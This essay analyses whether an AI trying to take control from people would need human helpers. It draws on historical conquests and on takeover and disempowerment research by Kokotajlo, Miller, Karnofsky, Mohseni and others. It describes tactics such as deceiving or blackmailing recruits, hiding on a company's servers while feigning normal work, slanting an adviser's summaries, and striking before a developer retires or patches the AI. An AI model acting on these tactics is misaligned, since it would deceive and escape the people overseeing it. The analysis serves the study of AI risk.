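If the worker finds out what is going on, he could go to the police or, like Omichund, ask to be paid for his silence. But he could reveal only what he had seen, and he might not know that his employer was an AI. His messages could still be important evidence. Krook notes that where the user is anonymous, the worker may be the only person the police can identify.

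Keeping helpers ignorant also makes a plan less reliable. A courier with one line of instructions cannot notice that something has gone wrong and find another way, as a general who knows the aim can. Suppose a plan needs ten separate tasks, and each worker has a 90% chance of doing the task properly. All ten will succeed only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). Hiring two people for each task raises this to about 90%, if their failures are unrelated. But if each worker also has a 2% chance of becoming suspicious and reporting the job, the chance of at least one report rises from 18% with ten workers to 33% with twenty.

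Unwitting workers can replace porters and messengers, but they are poor substitutes for defectors, because some services can't be supplied unknowingly. Mir Jafar could not have held back his cavalry at Plassey without knowing that he was betraying Siraj, and Lü Wenhuan's relatives had to know what they were joining. The Jagat Seths found the British a general they could trust to act against his own ruler, which no number of $25 errands could have achieved.

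### Robots and the people behind computing

A robot would not ask what a job was for or tell a newspaper about it. Robots already do a great deal of work in places that people have arranged for them, such as welding car bodies and carrying silicon wafers between machines in chip factories. Homes and building sites are much harder for them because no two are the same and people keep moving things.

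General-purpose robots still need human help to learn. Y Combinator's *RentAHuman*, a profile of the company on its investor's website, lists work RentAHuman has arranged in 2026, including people recording household chores to train robots. The company makes money from the idea that agents need human hands, so its general claims deserve some caution. But its customers would be unlikely to pay for these recordings if they already had enough. The workers are supplying a skill in advance, as did the people whose writing trained language models.

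Human operators have also done tasks that robots could not yet do on their own. When the company 1X began taking orders for its household robot NEO in October 2025, it told customers that a person could control the robot remotely for chores it had not yet been trained to do. A buyer who saw NEO fold a shirt therefore could not assume that it was doing so on its own.

An AI also depends on physical work that it does not have to arrange. Technicians replace failed parts in data centres, electricians maintain the power supply, and crews repair the lines after storms. If an AI outsider were running in those data centres, all of these people would be unwittingly helping it by doing their ordinary jobs. But they would be in a much stronger position than somebody hired to deliver flowers, because they or their employers could switch the machines off once they knew about it.

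Many of them are also hard to replace. In July 2023 TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's most advanced chips, announced that its first factory in Arizona would begin production in 2025 instead of 2024. Mark Liu, its chairman at the time, said there were not enough skilled workers to install the equipment, and the company sent experienced technicians from Taiwan to train local workers. TSMC had plenty of money, but few workers in the United States had ever fitted out a chip factory of this kind, so an AI with as much money would have faced the same shortage.

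The power supply relies on scarce skills too. Most large transformers are built to order, with much of the winding done by hand, and a replacement can take more than a year to arrive. These skills are closer to Liu Zheng's knowledge of river warfare than to a sepoy's service, because an outsider could not hire just anyone who applied. How soon a shortage of workers would matter depends on the job. A data centre might have problems within days or weeks without its repair crew, but it could run for years on the chips it already had.

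## Would an AI need human intermediaries, and for how long?

If a data centre can run for years on the chips it already has, an AI outsider that could win within a year would not need anybody to make new ones. Its need for people therefore depends partly on how long its attempt would take. The argument that it would need them has three premises:

1. An early AI outsider would lack something it could not succeed without, such as a repair crew, a legal owner for its property or an official whom others obey.
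2. People control that thing.
3. The AI could neither take it from them nor replace it in time.

If all three are true of even one resource, the AI needs somebody's cooperation, although that person may not know who they are helping. The first two premises are hard to deny for the AI systems of 2026, which cannot own property or repair their own power lines. The third is much less certain, because it depends on how soon the AI must act. It might need many people to act this month, but nobody if it could wait for better robots.

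### Conquest by alliance

Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, draws lessons for AI from three early sixteenth-century conquerors, including Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal within a few years. None of them had overwhelming technology, and some of Afonso's enemies had more cannons than he did. Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, attributes the conquerors' success to a modest technical lead combined with better strategy and diplomacy. Cortés attacked Tenochtitlan in 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 local warriors.

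In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo called military takeover "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". Each victory brings allies who can fight in the next battle, and people tend to obey whoever they expect others to obey. An AI might rise the same way, by advising one group of people in a conflict with another and eventually becoming that group's real ruler.

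This argument explains how a small force can win without overwhelming technology. It does not show that a force with overwhelming technology would also need allies, and Kokotajlo accepts that an AI might have such technology. His cases support only the claim that an AI with a modest advantage would need allies.

Kokotajlo also warned that he was not a historian and had not studied the cases in detail. When readers objected that he had neglected disease, he limited his conclusion to times of chaos, then withdrew the limit after reading three long histories. In his summary of the Mexican war, he marvels at how shrewdly the Spaniards chose their friends in a country they did not know, but he never mentions Malinche, or the people of Cempoala, who told Cortés that Tlaxcala was Moctezuma's enemy. Some of the cunning he credits to the conquerors came from local people. An AI would be less likely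 to need that particular help, because it could read about the rivalries between modern states.

Commenters on the talk also pointed out that the peoples of Mexico were often hostile to one another and were looking for allies themselves, and that the Spaniards left most local governments in place for years. Tlaxcala and Cortés were using each other. Most of Kokotajlo's evidence therefore concerns allies with their own armies and aims, and an AI that needed a whole state on its side would face a much harder task than one that needed only a clerk.

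### Rivals and deadlines

The economist James Miller also starts from Cortés, but adds a reason an AI might hurry. He imagines several groups of AIs, all growing stronger relative to people and each hoping to end up in control. The first group to seize lightly defended resources, such as data centres, would gain an advantage over the others, but it would also start a war with humanity, which it might lose if it moved too early. Human allies could make a group strong enough to move before its rivals. Cortés was under similar pressure, because other Europeans might have taken Mexico if he had waited.

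Rivalry can matter a great deal, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a group of AIs acting alone would have a 20% chance of winning now and a 90% chance in three years. Without rivals, it should wait, and it can ignore offers of human help. But if there is a 50% chance each year that a rival strikes first, the group has only a 12.5% chance (0.5³) of still being free to act after three years, so waiting gives it about an 11% chance of winning. It does better to strike at once, and allies who raised its chance from 20% to 60% would be very valuable.

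Miller's argument assumes that the groups have different goals and that none pulls far ahead quickly. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, thinks it reasonably likely that AIs built by similar methods would share many goals, or would find it easier to cooperate with one another than with people. In that case, the AIs would have less reason to rush. Rivalry between the groups could also help people, who might back one group against another or refuse them all. Miller thinks humanity might defeat the first AIs that try to take over, just as the Aztecs could have defeated Cortés.

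An AI could face a deadline from its developer as well as from rivals. It would have to act quickly if it expected the developer to retire it or to fix the weakness it had used to escape.

### Allies who own the servers

In a scenario Karnofsky describes, a company has enough computing power to run several hundred million copies of an AI about as capable as a human remote worker. If the copies turned against people, governments could attack the few places that housed most of the servers, so the AIs would want a base of their own. Human allies could rent servers and buy land for it. Because the base would officially belong to people, the authorities might not realize what it was for.

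He suggests that AIs could recruit these allies by deception, by blackmail, or by honestly promising to treat them well after taking over. But he treats allies as one option among several. The AIs might instead use the company's own servers while pretending to do their normal work, or use military drones they already operated to attack the drones' owners. His scenario is better evidence that allies would be useful than that an AI would need them.

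People might also doubt an honest promise. Lü Wenhuan's relatives could see that Khubilai had rewarded him, but the first people to side with an AI would have no earlier case to judge by, and the AI would need them less once it had won. Kokotajlo writes that the Spaniards broke their treaties with their local allies in Mexico, though a commenter on his talk points out that the Tlaxcalans kept a favoured status after the conquest. Miller thinks AIs might keep their promises to earn a good reputation. That reason would be strongest while an AI still had other people to recruit.

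### Taking power without many people

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in a 2025 report on coups that advanced AI could free a ruler from depending on other people. A dictator today needs soldiers, officials and workers, and any of them can refuse to obey. If AI systems and robots did their work and were loyal only to him, mutinies and strikes would threaten him much less. He could even replace the supporters who had helped him to power. Seizing power might not require automating a whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep the rest from intervening.

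The report deals with AI that outperforms the best human experts at tasks such as weapons design, planning and hacking. It considers human plotters, namely heads of state, military officers and the leaders of AI companies. Part of its argument also applies to an AI outsider, since a machine that can replace a soldier for a president can replace one for an AI too. But an AI outsider would not hold the plotters' positions. A president can order the army to buy autonomous weapons, and the head of an AI company can influence whom its next model obeys. An AI outsider would need somebody in such a position to deploy the machines, unless it could hack into them after people had deployed them for their own reasons.

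An ambitious official could become an intermediary without realizing it. One reader of *AI-enabled coups*, an online summary of the report, commented that a person who used AI to seize power would have to trust it and could not easily use other people to control it. He might therefore make it very easy for an AI with different goals to take power. The Jagat Seths made a similar mistake about the British.

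Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control without any plot. Companies and governments might replace workers and advisers with AI one decision at a time, each following its own incentives. This would weaken one reason institutions have served people, which is that they relied on human work and judgement. For example, a government that got its revenue from automated companies and used machines as police would have less reason to worry about a strike.

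This scenario involves no conquest, so it has no outsider and no intermediaries. It would still undermine the second premise of the argument for need, because after such a change people would no longer control much that an AI outsider lacked.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume technical progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose influence. This is a strong assumption, because people who saw their influence slipping could vote for limits, or strike while their work still mattered. They might not react if each step made life cheaper or easier, but anyone proposing such a scenario has to explain why they wouldn't.

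### Mohseni's model

Both arguments treat human leverage as something that could disappear. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, works out how much an AI would have to need people for trade to leave both sides better off than they would be without each other. In his model, people and AI divide a fixed stock of resources. People receive a share *x* and the AI keeps the rest, 1 − *x*. The result depends on three quantities:

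- θ (theta) is the AI's independence, meaning the fraction of its full productivity that it keeps without human help. At 0 it can produce nothing without people, and at 1 it does not need them.
- x̄ is the share people must receive in order to go on supplying labour, institutions and infrastructure.
- x_h is the share at which people are as well off as they were before AI.

Suppose the AI does not care about people at all, and would produce 100 if it had every resource and worked at full productivity. Without people, it produces 100θ. If it gives them a share large enough to keep them working, it produces 100(1 − *x*). It gains from the arrangement only if 1 − *x* is greater than θ, so it will give up less than 1 − θ. But people need at least x̄ to keep working and more than x_h to come out ahead. A share that suits both sides therefore exists only if:

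θ < 1 − max(x̄, x_h)

Here "max" means the larger of the two numbers.

To find x_h, Mohseni measures human welfare as 1 − e^(−*sx*), where *x* is the share of resources people have and *s* is how productively they can use them. Before AI, people had all the resources (*x* = 1) and *s* was 1. Their welfare is the same as before when *sx* = 1, so x_h = 1/*s*. If AI makes people four times as productive, they need only a quarter of the resources to live as well as before, so x_h = 0.25. If x̄ is 0.1, the larger of x̄ and x_h is 0.25, and the limit on θ is 0.75.

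| AI's independence (θ) | AI's output without people | Share at which the AI would break even | Can both sides gain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 50% | Yes |
| 0.7 | 70 | 30% | Yes |
| 0.75 | 75 | 25% | No |
| 0.9 | 90 | 10% | No |

In the last row, the AI would still lose a tenth of its output without people, but it would not give up the quarter of all resources that they need to live as well as before. People could therefore lose the benefit of being useful well before an AI stopped using them. Making the AI more capable does not change the limit if θ stays the same, because its output rises in the same proportion with and without people.

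An AI that satisfies the condition may still treat people badly. If it had nearly all the bargaining power, it would offer people only enough to keep them working, unless they could do better by refusing. In this example it would offer a share of 0.1, which gives them about 52% of their earlier welfare, and they would accept if a breakdown in bargaining would leave them with only half. Mohseni tested 16,384 combinations of values. The condition held in 62.3% of them, but people ended up better off through trade in only 36.8%. These figures depend on the ranges he chose and are not forecasts.

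People would also have leverage if they could do enough damage. Omichund had this kind of leverage. In this example, if the AI were fully independent and did not care about them, people would need to be able to destroy more than a quarter of its output to keep their earlier welfare. But as the AI's output grew, the same damage would be a smaller fraction of it.

### Which people would keep leverage

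An AI might depend on some people and not on others. Mohseni finds that if several identical groups can supply what the AI lacks, each gets only what it would have had without a deal, just as competition can leave interchangeable intermediaries with nothing. A group can bargain for more only if it controls a chokepoint, an input that the AI cannot get from anyone else. The owners of the most advanced chip factories might be such a group if they acted together.

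In Mohseni's example, 5% of the population controls a chokepoint. He scores the AI's alignment from 0 to 1 by how much weight it gives human welfare compared with its own goal. Even with an alignment of 0, the small group stays better off than before AI until θ passes 0.92. Everyone else needs an alignment of 0.81 to be better off when θ is only 0.5.

But the example also assumes that everyone else has less bargaining power and loses more if bargaining fails. These two assumptions create the gap, because with the small group's values for both, everyone else would need no alignment at θ = 0.5. The assumptions are plausible for people whom an AI could easily replace. The numbers are less certain than the lesson about chokepoints, which is that control over computing could protect the people who have it and nobody else.

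Mohseni assumes without proof that a more capable AI would also be more independent. He likewise assumes that its bargaining power would grow, that people would lose more from a failed bargain, and that the damage they could do would shrink compared with its output. He allows that new kinds of human work might keep appearing, in which case the AI's need for people might never end.

A single number for independence also can't show how independence varies with the kind of work and the length of time. Without repair crews, an AI might keep nearly all of its productivity for a day but lose most of it within a year. Its θ would be close to 1 for a quick seizure of power and much lower for permanent rule. An AI outsider could therefore manage without people while it took control but need them soon afterwards, as the Germans in Cameroon needed chiefs once the fighting was over.

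### Why an AI might leave people alone

Matthew Barnett argued in 2024 that an AI that no longer needs people also has less reason to harm them. Mohseni agrees, provided the AI's goals are limited and people care only about what they can consume. But he adds that people may also want to be able to correct the AI, and that it would accept correction only if it cared about them to some degree. An AI with unlimited goals could also want the land and energy that people use, and it could outbid people for them without attacking anyone. Barnett's argument is persuasive for an AI that wants little, but it concerns the AI's motives, and an AI that did want control might still need help to get it.

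Thompson (2026) argues in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* that even a selfish AI too strong for any government to punish would usually leave people something. If people could move to a rival AI's territory, plundering them would drive them away. If one AI ruled everyone, taking everything would ruin next year's production. And if the AI had only one chance to take what people made, they could produce just enough for themselves until it paid them in advance. The governor of Gujarat faced a similar limit when he took Khushalchand Jhaveri's silver by force.

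Whether a single ruling AI would plunder people or tax them depends on how patient it is. Suppose it can take 100 by plunder this year and 10 in every later year, or collect 40 in tax every year. It should tax them if it values income received next year at more than two-thirds of the same amount received this year, since (100 − 40)/(100 − 10) is about 0.67. Thompson expects an AI to be patient because it has no natural lifespan. But Miller's rival AIs would have good reason to be impatient, and so would an AI that expected its developer to shut it down.

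Thompson and Mohseni disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they use different standards. Thompson asks whether an AI would take everything, and regards a heavily taxed population as having escaped the worst. Mohseni asks whether people would be better off than before AI, and a heavily taxed population might not be.

Thompson's argument is weakest for an AI that does not need human work. He accepts that such an AI might still harm people, for example through pollution, and suggests that they could pay it to stop, but it is hard to see what they could offer an AI that needed nothing from them. Mohseni mentions the horses and mules of the United States, most of which disappeared after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. They could still pull ploughs, but that was not enough to justify feeding so many.

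### How dependence could end

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models how AIs' dependence on people might protect people for a time. The AIs in the model do not plan. They belong to lineages, which are families of systems that share software and equipment and can therefore all fail at once. If people are more likely to restore the systems that have helped them, a helpful lineage can grow faster in the long run, even though helping uses up some of its resources.

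This protection weakens as AIs learn to restore themselves, but it can also weaken without any new technology. Suppose technicians can restore 10,000 systems after a failure. That is every system if there are 10,000, but only 1% if there are a million, so a lineage gains much less from the technicians' goodwill. People may also stop checking which systems deserve help, because checking takes effort and everybody shares the benefit. But while AIs cannot restore themselves at all, a shrinking human population weakens the AIs too, and in the model they cannot drive that population to zero.

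Lo and Zhao's model does not describe an AI outsider that chooses its strategy. Such an AI could try to end its dependence on people, perhaps by paying them to build the robots that would replace them. Each worker might find the pay attractive even if together they were giving up their leverage.

Mohseni points out that an AI whose power is growing cannot credibly promise to offer the same terms later. People who foresee this might halt its development while they still can, even if a reliable promise would have made both sides better off. He recommends building ways to bind AI to future terms before people lose the ability to halt it. But such an arrangement would have to constrain an AI that might later outwit whoever enforced it.

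### People who are cheap but not necessary

An AI might hire people for work it could do itself because they cost less. Suppose an hour of its computing time is worth $50 when it does research. Checking a warehouse's records would take it an hour, and a person will do the job for $20, which saves the AI $30. If everybody refused, the AI would do the job itself and lose only that $30, so no worker could get more than $50.

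By the tests of dependence, the worker helped, but nobody in his role was indispensable. A job advertisement from an AI is therefore poor evidence that it needs anyone, especially if the work is remote, as most jobs on RentAHuman were. Conquerors have also used people they did not need. For example, the Mongols could probably have taken Xiangyang without Lü Wenhuan's surrender.

The economics writer Noah Smith, whom Mohseni discusses, argues that people might keep well-paid jobs even if AI became better at everything, because computing is limited and AI would concentrate on its most valuable work. Thompson also relies on this principle, called comparative advantage. Smith recognizes an exception. If energy could produce more computing, it might be worthwhile to starve people and use the energy they would have used for that. Mohseni adds that comparative advantage only guarantees that human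 work is worth something to the AI, not that it is worth enough for people to live on.

An AI outsider in hiding would have less use for cheap labour than an ordinary business does, because every worker is a possible witness. If hiring somebody saved it $30 but carried a 1% chance of a report that would cost it $1 million, the expected loss would be $10,000, so it would do the job itself. It would hire people mainly when it had no other way to get the job done, or when the work looked so ordinary that nobody would think of reporting it.

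An outsider that uses intermediaries for convenience can come to depend on them if it lets its own methods lapse. An AI that relied on human electricians for years because they were cheap might have no robots ready to replace them when the electricians walked out.

### An AI in the interpreter's place

People could also come to depend on the AI. In Kokotajlo's scenario of people with AI advisers, the AI already advises people directly, so it does not have to look for an interpreter. A ministry might use it to translate foreign messages, summarize reports and draft replies. The minister would then know much of what his own officials had written only through the AI. Cortés was in a similar position with Malinche, whose Nahuatl he could not check.

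Such an adviser would become an AI outsider if it tried to take control against the wishes of the people who relied on it, not merely because they relied on it. Its position would then be very useful, because it could leave a warning out of a summary or make one choice sound safer than another. It would still need officials to sign orders and soldiers to carry them out, but it would not have to find these people, pay them or reveal its purpose, because they would think they were following their own government's decisions.

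A useful service can become a means of control, as the Nizam of Hyderabad found with his British troops. A ministry could end up in the same position if it dismissed the people whose work an AI adviser had taken over. It might recover from losing the AI within days if it still had staff who could read the original documents, but training new staff could take a long time if the old ones had left years before.

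It could probably replace one AI with another much faster, so it would depend more on having an AI adviser than on having any particular one. A model from a different company would also check the first better than a second copy would, because it would be less likely to make the same mistakes.

Like Malinche in 1519, an AI adviser would have more power over what others heard than over its own fate, as long as people could switch it off, retrain it or replace it. But they would need a reason to do so, and a minister who read only the adviser's summaries would have to learn of its faults from someone else.
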